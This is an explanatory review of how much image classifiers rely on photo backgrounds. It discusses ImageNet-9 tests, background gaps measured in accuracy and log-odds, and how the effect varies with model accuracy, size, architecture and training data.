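# How reliance on image backgrounds changes with model scale, architecture and pretraining data

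## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that labels a photograph by choosing from a list, with labels such as "polar bear" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of photographs, which mostly show objects in their usual surroundings. A network can therefore learn to use the surroundings as well as the object when choosing a label. Background reliance is how much its label for the object depends on those surroundings.

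A fall in accuracy from one scene to another suggests that a classifier relies on the background, but a further test is needed to find out how much of the fall the background explains. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) grouped wildlife photographs by background and tested a CLIP model (a kind trained on captioned web images). It recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass, but the bears on grass may also differ in pose, distance or lighting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for some CLIP models, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of photograph in this collection hardly shrinks when the background is removed.

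### Foreground, background, context and spurious cues

The foreground is the pixels of the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels. Even a prominent object is background if the label doesn't refer to it. In a photograph of a guardsman labelled "bearskin" (his tall fur cap), his face and tunic are background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists bearskin among the classes that networks detect from the surroundings almost regardless of the object, apparently because of the uniforms.

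"Context" covers the scene, the other objects in it and the relations between them, as in the review *Context in object detection* (2025). Each of these can mislead a model separately. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a collection of errors by models that process images and text together, distinguishes between describing a person as skiing because they are holding ski poles and describing a person as wet because there is a lake nearby. Both cues count as background here, but a test that replaces only the scenery would detect reliance on the lake and could miss reliance on the poles.

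A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is not part of the object. Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because the phase of the moon affects both; changing the tide would not change the light. Similarly, removing the snow around a polar bear would not change its species. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) writes a spurious correlation as a pair ⟨*y*, *a*⟩ of a class label *y* and an attribute *a*, where one attribute can occur with several labels. Researchers can measure accuracy separately on the group of images that matches each pair, such as polar bears on grass. Networks learn spurious cues because they often predict the label very well within the training data.

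### Why training rewards the use of backgrounds

Training changes a network's weights step by step so as to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For classification the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the whole of image i, yᵢ its label, and p the probability that the network assigns. Any pattern that raises p(yᵢ | xᵢ) on average lowers the loss, whether the pattern lies in the fur or in the snow. No term in the formula distinguishes the two.

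ImageNet, the source of most results in this field, gives each photograph one label for its classification task and does not mark where the object is. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the organisers added a localisation task in 2011, in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether programs had learned the object's own appearance rather than its context. It is also often unclear which object the label refers to. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class. One extreme example, labelled "computer mouse", contains objects from at least 11 other classes.

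In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on other data. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify by position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted the training images, so testing on similar images could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

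In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial service correctly labelled a cow on a pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but its top labels for a cow on a beach were water, beach and the like. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so each camera's background hardly varies. A network trained on ten locations had an error rate of 19.06% on new pictures from those locations and 41.04% on pictures from unfamiliar ones. Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background, cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate still more than doubled at unfamiliar locations, so something other than the wider scene, perhaps lighting or camera angle, must account for part of the difficulty.

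### Three senses of reliance

Discussions of background reliance often conflate three properties of a model: it can predict an image's label from the background alone, a conflicting background can cause it to misclassify the object, and it cannot recognise the object without the background.

Networks can predict an image's label from the background alone far more often than chance. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the objects from photographs in nine broad classes and trained networks on what remained. These networks chose the right class about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds carry information about the label, but not whether a network trained on intact photographs uses it. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) came closer to an answer by testing existing models on photographs in which they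 had replaced the object with plausible scenery. Six representative models still gave the missing object's label for 13.3% of the images on average, out of a thousand possible classes. However, a model that can do this might still give the background little weight when the object is visible.

A background misleads a model when the object is visible but the background pulls the answer towards another class. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks strongly push CLIP towards the answers "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the labelled object has nothing to do with trains. The background gap (accuracy with a background from the object's own class minus accuracy with one from a random class) measures how often backgrounds mislead a model on average. Xiao and colleagues instead searched for the worst case and found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background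 made the network answer with the background's class. This shows that the network can be misled, but not how often ordinary photographs would mislead it. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from less and less similar classes. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairings to the least similar, and it declined in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP.

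Relying on the background can also mean needing it to recognize an object, and people need it too. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers an image for a fifth of a second and asked them to name the object at a marked position. When only the contents of a tight box were visible, the volunteers named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Restoring the rest of the image multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by only 1.1 for the largest. For a neural network built for the task, the factors were 2.5 and 1.05 respectively.

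Xiao and colleagues estimated that ordinary classifiers need the background for about 35% of images. This is probably too high, because they replaced each original background with a randomly chosen one, and some of the replacements will have misled the network. Bersch and colleagues instead placed objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. Even a black background is unfamiliar to a network, so part of that drop may come from the unfamiliarity.

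The same model can need the background to recognise one object and be misled by it when classifying another. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) gave a CLIP model a short list of candidate labels and a tight crop of a car. The model classified the crop as "plug" with 46% confidence, but the whole photograph as "car" with 80%. It classified a crop of an apple as "apple" with 99% confidence, but the whole photograph as "tennis ball" with 89%.

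### When using context is sensible

Elementary probability gives a standard. Let *f* be the foreground, *b* the background and *y* the label, and suppose that foreground and background are independent once the label is fixed. Then

P(y | f, b) ∝ P(y) · P(f | y) · P(b | y).

A background that changes a classifier's answer is not in itself evidence of a fault. Suppose polar bears and brown bears are equally common, and snow appears behind polar bears 20 times as often. A sharp view of a brown bear might give odds of 1,000 to 1 for "brown bear", which snow in the background would reduce to 50 to 1. A blurred view might give odds of only 2 to 1, which snow would change to 10 to 1 for "polar bear". That answer will sometimes be wrong, but it is the best one available.

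Relying on the background can become a problem in two ways. A network may give the background more weight than the object, even when the object is perfectly clear. Or it may weigh the evidence well by the standards of its training data, but then meet photographs in which P(b | y), the probability of background b given class y, has changed. This is a distribution shift, a difference between training and test data. Janouskova and colleagues illustrate it with a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow would suggest a snow leopard, and with generated pictures, in which a dolphin can appear on the moon. They also object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious, and show a dog that would be nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture. People seem to balance object and background better than networks do. Geirhos and colleagues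 note that people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing.

### The models and how researchers use them

Most of the models discussed here are connected in some way to ImageNet, an image collection that dates from 2009. Its standard version, ImageNet-1k, dates from 2012 and has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on the validation images.

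Supervised convolutional networks learn from images with human labels. They build features by applying small filters in many layers, and they combine information from distant parts of an image only in the later layers. ResNet-50, a network of this type often used for comparison, averages its final features over all positions, including the background, before it computes the class scores.

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and adds a "classification token", which collects the information used to classify the image. A name such as ViT-L/16 gives the model size (here Large, with 307 million parameters) and the patch width.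 These models did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but outperformed them when trained on collections of 14 to 300 million images. Comparisons of the two architectures therefore have to take the training data into account.

Self-supervised models learn from images without human labels. One method trains a network to produce matching lists of numbers for two crops of the same photograph. Another hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. The resulting representations have no class names attached, so classification requires a further step. Researchers train both architectures this way.

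CLIP models learn from images and their captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. The image network can be convolutional or a transformer, so a CLIP model and an ImageNet classifier may differ in data, training method and architecture at once.

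Researchers use a pretrained model in three main ways. Zero-shot use applies the model without further training. For CLIP, this means turning each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a polar bear" and choosing the phrase most similar to the image. A linear probe keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a final linear layer on labelled examples. Fine-tuning trains all the weights further, usually with a new final layer. The choice affects robustness as well as accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that fine-tuning is more accurate than a linear probe on data like the fine-tuning data, but can be less accurate under a large distribution shift.

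If a larger or more extensively trained model recognises more polar bears on grass, there are two possible explanations. The model may rely less on the background, so that changing the background affects its answer less. Or it may rely on the background just as much, but its training data may include more of the combinations of object and background that appear in the test.

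## How is background reliance measured, and when can two models be compared?

The most direct way to measure background reliance is to keep the object fixed, change its background and see whether the model's answer changes. Xiao and colleagues made the ImageNet-9 test set for this purpose in 2020. A model's background gap on this test depends on how well it recognises the objects as well as on how much it relies on backgrounds, so the gap alone is not a reliable way to rank models.

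### The construction of ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The grouping follows WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They needed broad classes because too few ImageNet photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle an annotator drew around the object. They kept only photographs with exactly one box and ended up with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class.

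To cut out an object they used GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rough region such as a box and separates foreground from background pixel by pixel. To obtain a background without its object, they removed the whole box and filled the hole with copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They avoided neural networks that fill holes automatically, because such a network might have learned that the best way to complete a flower is to put an insect on it. The versions that matter most here are these:

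| Version | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copied scenery | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

In Mixed-Rand the background carries no information about the label, although about one background in nine still matches by chance. In Mixed-Next every background conflicts with the object, and all objects of a class get backgrounds from the same wrong class. The background gap compares two of the versions:

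background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Mixed-Same is the control because it contains the same pasted objects as Mixed-Rand. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background shows. One network that Xiao and colleagues trained scored 96.3% on Original, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would put the effect of the background at 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those points were already lost on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds come from the right class. Some of the 6.4 may still be a real effect of the background, because "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes and a background from the right class can be quite wrong for a particular bird.

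Only-BG-T also leaks information about the object, because the outline of the filled box can reveal the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, so it could not learn anything about scenery. It still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

The gap is an average over whole versions, but individual images can also be compared. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object in the same place. It then repeats the comparison with the background appearance removed altogether, to check that the result does not depend on one particular replacement.

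### Other kinds of test

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the object alone and then to the background alone, and compared the resulting accuracies using a score called relative foreground sensitivity. Other researchers sort unedited photographs by background, as Wang and colleagues did with wildlife pictures for CounterAnimal. Researchers can also use image generators to show the same class in many places, as in Spawrious, one of several datasets that Li (2026) reviews in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*. Attribution maps mark the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. *Concept Regions Matter* combines an attribution method for CLIP with a benchmark that shows 33 classes on the same set of backgrounds.

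These tests have different weaknesses. Sorted photographs differ in more than their backgrounds, and a generator may alter the object along with the scene. Noise damages a background without suggesting a different class, so it is better for testing whether a model needs the background than whether the background can mislead it. An attribution map does not change the picture, so it cannot show how the model would have answered with a different background. Moayeri and colleagues found that inspecting such maps by eye missed differences between models that the noise test revealed.

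### Why a smaller gap need not mean less background use

In the earlier example of bears and snow, object and background each multiplied the odds of a label by some factor. On a logarithmic scale, such contributions add up. For an accuracy p the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). Let *a* be the contribution of the object and *b* that of the background:

matching background: ln(p/(1−p)) = a + b

conflicting background: ln(p/(1−p)) = a − b

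For example, a weak model with a = 1 and b = 0.5 has an accuracy of 81.8% with matching backgrounds and 62.2% with conflicting ones, a gap of 19.5 points (calculated before rounding). A stronger model with a = 3 and the same b has accuracies of 97.1% and 92.4%, a gap of 4.7 points. The gap is smaller because the stronger model is much better at recognising objects, even though the background has the same weight in both models.

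This happens because accuracy has a ceiling. A small shift d in the log-odds changes an accuracy p by about p(1−p)·d, which is 0.25d at 50% and less than 0.05d at 95%. Accuracy has a floor too, so a very poor model with a = −3 would also have a gap of 4.7 points. As models improve, the gap could therefore grow and then shrink even if b stayed constant.

Two common remedies are to divide the gap by the accuracy on matching backgrounds, which gives the relative drop, or to subtract log-odds instead of accuracies. *Too Big to Fool* (2024), a study of language models, argues for the relative drop with the example of a model A that falls from 80% to 75% and a model B that falls from 60% to 55%. The raw drop is the same, but B has lost a larger share of its correct answers. On the log-odds scale the order is reversed:

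| Model | Accuracy before and after | Raw gap (points) | Relative drop | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 81.8% → 62.2% | 19.5 | 23.9% | 1.00 |
| a = 3, b = 0.5 | 97.1% → 92.4% | 4.7 | 4.8% | 1.00 |
| A in *Too Big to Fool* | 80% → 75% | 5.0 | 6.3% | 0.29 |
| B in *Too Big to Fool* | 60% → 55% | 5.0 | 8.3% | 0.20 |

Model A looks more robust than model B by the relative drop. It looks less robust by log-odds because its errors grew by a quarter (from 20% to 25%), while model B's grew by only an eighth. In the first two rows, the relative drop differs by a factor of five although b is the same, so it also fails to correct for the ceiling.

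*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on why people tend to believe statements they have heard before, points out that the effects of two factors can add up on one scale and appear to interact on another. The claim that backgrounds affect better models less describes an interaction of this kind, between background and model quality, so it may hold for accuracies but fail for log-odds.

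More accurate models can show smaller accuracy drops on a new test set even when nobody has deliberately changed the backgrounds. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set built to imitate the original ImageNet validation set as closely as possible. All the models lost accuracy on it, but the more accurate ones lost less. A shrinking background gap is therefore not enough by itself to show that models rely less on backgrounds.

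The raw gap is still the right measure of how many more errors a camera will make when it moves from pasture to beach, and by that standard the model with a = 3 is better. The log-odds difference is suited to testing whether a model gives the background less weight, provided that the additive model is roughly right. If all the accuracies are above 50% and the more accurate model has the larger raw gap, its log-odds difference is also larger, so the two measures agree. Models that do about equally well on matching backgrounds can also be compared fairly safely.

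Small differences between gaps may also be due to chance. The ImageNet-9 test set has 4,050 images, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and each gap is the difference between two such accuracies.

### Averages hide differences between images

The additive model describes a single image, but published results usually give one accuracy for a whole test set. Taking the log-odds of an average accuracy generally gives a different result from averaging the log-odds of each image. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives the example of a medical treatment that multiplies every person's odds of an outcome by 10. Because people's initial odds vary widely, the odds computed from the two group averages differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

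Photographs also differ widely in their object evidence, a. Suppose a = 5 for half of the images and a = −1 for the other half, with b = 0.5 throughout. The average accuracy is then 68.7% with matching backgrounds and 58.6% with conflicting ones. The log-odds of these averages differ by 0.44, although the difference is 1 for every image. A second model with the same b, but with object evidence that varies less from image to image, would get a figure closer to 1 and would wrongly seem to rely more on the background. Raw gaps avoid this problem because subtracting the average accuracies gives the same result as averaging the gaps for individual images. Log-odds computed from published accuracies are therefore only a rough correction for the ceiling.

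Analysing individual images helps. For each of their 35 models, Bersch and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to predict whether the model classifies an image correctly, based on how dissimilar the background's class is to the object's. The odds of a correct answer fell by 3.7% on average for every 100 steps of dissimilarity, on a scale of about a thousand steps. The steepest slope was about 1.7 times the shallowest, while the raw drops in accuracy varied by a factor of about two. Even these slopes are averages in the sense of Daniel and colleagues, because dissimilarity was the only predictor, so the regression did not account for how hard each object was to classify. The slopes are good evidence that accuracy declines in every model, but weaker evidence about which model relies most on the background.

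Another option is to compare the probabilities that a network assigns to the correct class before and after the background changes. This avoids averaging over images, but the result then depends on the network's confidence. If one network's internal scores are twice another's, its log-odds move twice as far even though both networks give the same answers. The size of a response can also mislead in other ways. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, gradually revealed pairs of ImageNet-9 images that differ only in the background, and recorded how far apart the model's scores were at each stage. Some differences appeared while the images were partly hidden and vanished once they were complete. In cases from 72 models with nearly the same total response, the size of the response identified the model's separately measured behaviour only 35.0% of the time. Splitting the response by whether it agreed with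 the final difference raised this to 96.4%.

### Edges, masks and the choice of backgrounds

Mixed-Same removes the effect of pasting only if pasting does equal harm on every background. A rough edge may be more visible on snow than in a forest, which would make a model sensitive to edges seem sensitive to backgrounds. Li partly addressed this by excluding classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. Blurring the pasted objects' edges or trimming them by one pixel then changed the measured effect of hard backgrounds by at most 0.3 points.

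Bersch and colleagues looked for such side effects in nearly a million composites. Of 18 properties, including the object's size, position and outline, none had a correlation above 0.027 with the dissimilarity of the background. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, controlling for jumps in brightness and colour at the edges barely changed the decline in accuracy. Edges and object size therefore do not explain the decline. The average drop between the most similar and most dissimilar backgrounds shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9 after controlling for differences between the individual cut-out objects, so about a third of the apparent drop came from the particular objects used.

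Poor masks can bias a result in either direction. If some snow stays attached to a polar bear, it remains as a helpful cue on the new background, and the test underestimates background reliance. If the mask cuts off the bear's head, the object is harder to recognise on any background, which lowers the model's overall accuracy. Xiao and colleagues removed the worst masks from the test set by hand, along with background-only images in which a second, unmarked object of the same class was still visible. Bersch and colleagues filled the holes in their backgrounds under human supervision, because automatic filling often produced repeated textures or left parts of the object behind. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) had people rate the quality of the composites so that users can check whether a result depends on the bad ones.

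The choice of objects and backgrounds also affects the result. Li measured how much accuracy 20 classifiers lost when an object moved from plain grey to one of eight backgrounds. The loss was 51 points for airplanes on buildings, but about 2 points at most for dogs on any background. A test made up mainly of dogs would suggest much less reliance on backgrounds than one made up of airplanes. Bersch and colleagues examined 260 backgrounds and found that for 76 of them, accuracy rose as the object became less similar to the background's own class. These 76 were more often streets, rooms and other human surroundings than natural scenes. Accuracy gaps from different test sets are therefore not comparable, even if the measure has the same name.

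### Coarse labels

Broad classes hide some of the errors that backgrounds cause. If a sea background changes a model's answer from "robin" to "albatross", ImageNet-9 counts both answers as "bird" and records no effect, while a test with all thousand ImageNet classes would count an error. Broad classes also raise accuracy, which brings models closer to 100% and shrinks their gaps.

A model with a thousand classes needs a rule for converting its output into one of the broader labels. The rule can change the answer, so two models are comparable only if both use the same one. Suppose a network gives four dog breeds a probability of 0.15 each and "cheetah" 0.25. If the label comes from the most probable class, the answer is "carnivore". If the probabilities within each broad class are added first, as Li does, the answer is "dog" with 0.60. ImageNet-9 merges 116 ImageNet classes into "dog" and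 16 into "fish", so the choice of rule will not affect all classes equally.

### Test images chosen by a model's errors

Some test sets contain only images that an existing model got wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each recognise 70% of a collection and their errors are unrelated. If the test set keeps only the images that the first model misclassified, the first model's accuracy on it is 0% and the second's is still 70%. Real models share many of their errors, so close relatives of the model used to select the images will also look worse than they are, and a model with a different architecture or different training data may look better only because it makes different errors.

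Models cannot be compared by searching separately for each one's worst backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did for a single network, because each is then tested on different backgrounds. Li instead used half of 40 classifiers to choose one hard assignment of eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object, and tested it on the other half. The hardest of 40,320 possible assignments will look harder than it is, partly because of chance features of the photographs used. On those photographs, the chosen assignment lowered accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random assignments, with a lower bound of 5.2 points ignoring the search and 1.3 allowing for it. On 1,600 new photographs the drop was 6.6 points, with a lower bound of 4.2, so most of the difficulty was not specific to the classifiers or photographs used to find it.

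## Do more accurate ImageNet classifiers rely less on backgrounds?

More accurate ImageNet classifiers lose less accuracy when the background changes. Xiao and colleagues concluded in 2020 that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds, and the pattern also holds for newer models tested in 2025 and 2026. But most of the evidence consists of raw accuracy gaps, which can shrink as a model improves even if it gives the background the same weight as before. When the gaps are measured in log-odds, the decline Xiao and colleagues observed disappears for half of their networks and becomes smaller for the rest. Li's November 2026 test gives better evidence because accuracies on it average about 50%, well below the ceiling.

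### The ten networks of 2020

Xiao and colleagues took five convolutional networks already trained on all thousand ImageNet classes and trained five more on nine classes. They trained the second group on about 180,000 ImageNet photographs, with equal numbers per class.

In the table, "standard accuracy" means ImageNet accuracy for the first five networks and accuracy on unedited nine-class photographs for the other five. "Background alone" is accuracy on Only-BG-T, a set of images in which background covers the object. Xiao and colleagues published every column except the last, which is the difference between their accuracies in log-odds.

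| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Background alone | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 0.37 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet | 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 0.50 |
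| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | nine classes | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| ShuffleNet | nine classes | 95.7% | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-50 | nine classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 1.06 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | nine classes | 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 1.00 |
| VGG16 | nine classes | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 1.05 |

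The gap tends to fall as accuracy rises in both groups, but unevenly. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-b0's gap is twice as large. Xiao and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the ImageNet networks' accuracies for each version of the test. The lines for matching, random and conflicting backgrounds got closer together as ImageNet accuracy rose.

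Even highly accurate models can rely heavily on the background in particular images. Moayeri and colleagues found that noise in the background hurt such models less on average than noise on the object, but much more on some photographs.

These ten networks are now dated. All are convolutional, and the newest designs are from 2019. The most accurate of the ImageNet networks reaches 80.0%, compared with 88.9% for the most accurate classifier in Li's study.

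### The same gaps in log-odds

For the nine-class networks, the raw gap falls from 22.0 to 13.0 points, while the log-odds difference stays between 1.00 and 1.06. With 4,050 test images, each log-odds difference has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07 (treating the two versions of the test as independent samples), so the variation among them could easily be chance.

VGG16 is much more accurate than AlexNet, and the ceiling on accuracy is enough to explain its smaller gap between matching and random backgrounds. Changing from matching to random backgrounds lowers AlexNet's log-odds by 1.00. The same drop would take VGG16's accuracy from 91.0% to 78.9%, a gap of 12.1 points, and its actual gap is 13.0.

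The more accurate ImageNet networks do have a somewhat smaller gap in log-odds. It averages 0.61 for MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet-b0, the two least accurate, and 0.46 for the other three, a fall of about a quarter. The raw gap falls by about two fifths, from 12.8 points to 7.5. Without ResNet-50, the gap in log-odds falls by only about 15%, and five networks of different designs are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from differences in design.

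Better models therefore depend less on backgrounds in the sense that unfamiliar backgrounds cause them fewer additional mistakes, as a comparison of VGG16 with AlexNet shows. The 2020 figures suggest that the weight given to the background hardly changed among the nine-class networks. But they cannot settle whether better networks give it less weight, because log-odds of average accuracies also depend on how much the difficulty of the objects varies from image to image.

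### Why the ImageNet networks had smaller gaps

Training data made a larger difference than accuracy did. Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50x2 with both kinds of training, and the ImageNet-trained version of each had the smaller gap. The log-odds difference was also smaller, by about two thirds for ResNet-50 and by half for Wide-ResNet-50x2, so the ceiling on accuracy does not explain this result.

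The gap was smaller because the ImageNet-trained networks gained less from matching backgrounds, with little or no improvement on random ones. On matching backgrounds, the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the nine-class version. On random backgrounds, the two were about equally accurate, at 76.3% and 75.6%. The ImageNet version of Wide-ResNet-50x2 was less accurate than its nine-class version on both.

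Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the smaller gaps. One was that a network that must tell bird species apart might rely more on the bird, since many species share the same scenery. They took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine broad classes and trained ResNet-50 networks on the same photographs with labels of varying detail, from nine classes up to 144. The most detailed labels gave a gap of 13.3 points, 2.3 points smaller than with nine classes, but accuracy on unedited photographs also fell slightly.

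The other possible reason was the amount of data. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets of different sizes, the largest 16 times the smallest. Accuracy improved on every version of the test, but the gap stayed almost the same. When accuracies are above 50%, the same raw gap at a higher accuracy is a larger difference in log-odds, so there is no sign that more photographs of the same kind reduced reliance on the background. The largest set was only about a seventh the size of ImageNet and contained only the nine broad classes. The researchers left open whether photographs of other classes, or many more of the same classes, would help.

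The ImageNet networks may also have been less accurate on matching backgrounds and on backgrounds alone partly because they could predict any of the 630 classes outside the nine broad ones, some of which are scenery, such as "seashore". Those predictions are wrong whatever the background. The experiment with 144 labels could not test this explanation, because all 144 belonged to the nine broad classes.

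Training on Mixed-Rand images, which have random backgrounds, was the only method tested that worked better than ImageNet training. The resulting network was almost equally accurate on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and it was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than a network trained on the original photographs. Its advantage was 22.3 points on conflicting backgrounds. It was less accurate on unedited photographs, as expected of a network that cannot use typical backgrounds as clues. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors, did not help. Changing which backgrounds objects appear on in the training images can therefore greatly change how much a network relies on backgrounds, even when the architecture stays the same.

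### Backgrounds alone and the worst backgrounds

More accurate networks also tended to recognise more images from the background alone. In the nine-class group, background-only accuracy rose from 41.5% for AlexNet to 45.7% for VGG16, compared with 11% for guessing. In the ImageNet group, it was 15.7% for the least accurate network and 20.6% for the most accurate, although EfficientNet-b0 did hardly better than chance. All ten networks had trained on intact photographs, so they had evidently learned about backgrounds while learning to recognise objects.

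To explain this trend, Xiao and colleagues suggested that networks may need the background to reach their published accuracies, or that something in their design or training may bias them towards it. A simpler explanation is that better networks recognise everything better, including backgrounds. They need not give the background more weight when the object is clearly visible, and accuracy on backgrounds alone rose more slowly than accuracy on the composite images.

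The search for the worst backgrounds misled a network on 87.5% of objects (the abstract of the 2021 conference version by Xiao and colleagues gives "up to 88%"), but it did not compare networks of different accuracy, so it has no bearing on the trend. It did show that some backgrounds are far more misleading than others. The most effective insect background made a nine-class ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Choosing the most misleading insect background for each object raised this only to about 67%. Most insect backgrounds misled the network much less often, so an average over random backgrounds can hide a few that cause many errors.

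### Object focus in 326 models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to 326 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, self-supervised models and models trained on captioned images. Their measure, object focus, is one minus the background gap.

A gap of 7 points gives an object focus of 0.93, which was also the average (standard deviation 0.02). Hesse and colleagues describe object focus as the fraction of decisions based on the foreground, but the formula does not measure that. A model that guessed at random would score a perfect 1, and a model could use the background in every decision and still score 0.95 if the background seldom changed its answer.

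Object focus and ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 that they are unrelated). The trend that Xiao and colleagues saw in a handful of convolutional networks therefore also holds in a much larger and newer collection of models. However, object focus is a difference between two accuracies, so it cannot be converted to log-odds, and the ceiling on accuracy could explain much of the correlation.

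Larger models also tended to have higher object focus, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between object focus and number of parameters. The correlation between size and accuracy was only 0.31. Larger models are often trained on more data, so the correlation with object focus is not the effect of size alone. Hesse and colleagues found that size was more strongly related to the other qualities they measured among transformers than among convolutional networks. A much smaller model can still have higher object focus than a larger one. EVA02-B/14, a transformer with 87 million parameters, had an object focus of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for a CLIP model with 427 million.

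Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models chosen to differ mainly in one respect. The table converts their object focus scores to background gaps, rounded to whole points because they published the scores to two decimal places. The last column gives the significance level of the difference in the gap. They marked differences only when p was below 0.2.

| Comparison | Models per group | ImageNet accuracy | Background gap (points) | p |
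|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional: ImageNet-1k → larger ImageNet-21k | 14 | 82% → 84% | 7 → 5 | unmarked |
| Transformers: ImageNet-1k → larger ImageNet-21k | 16 | 81% → 84% | 6 → 5 | unmarked |
| Supervised → self-supervised with a linear probe | 13 | 81% → 75% | 7 → 12 | below 0.1 |
| Supervised → self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 25 | 81% → 84% | 7 → 5 | below 0.05 |
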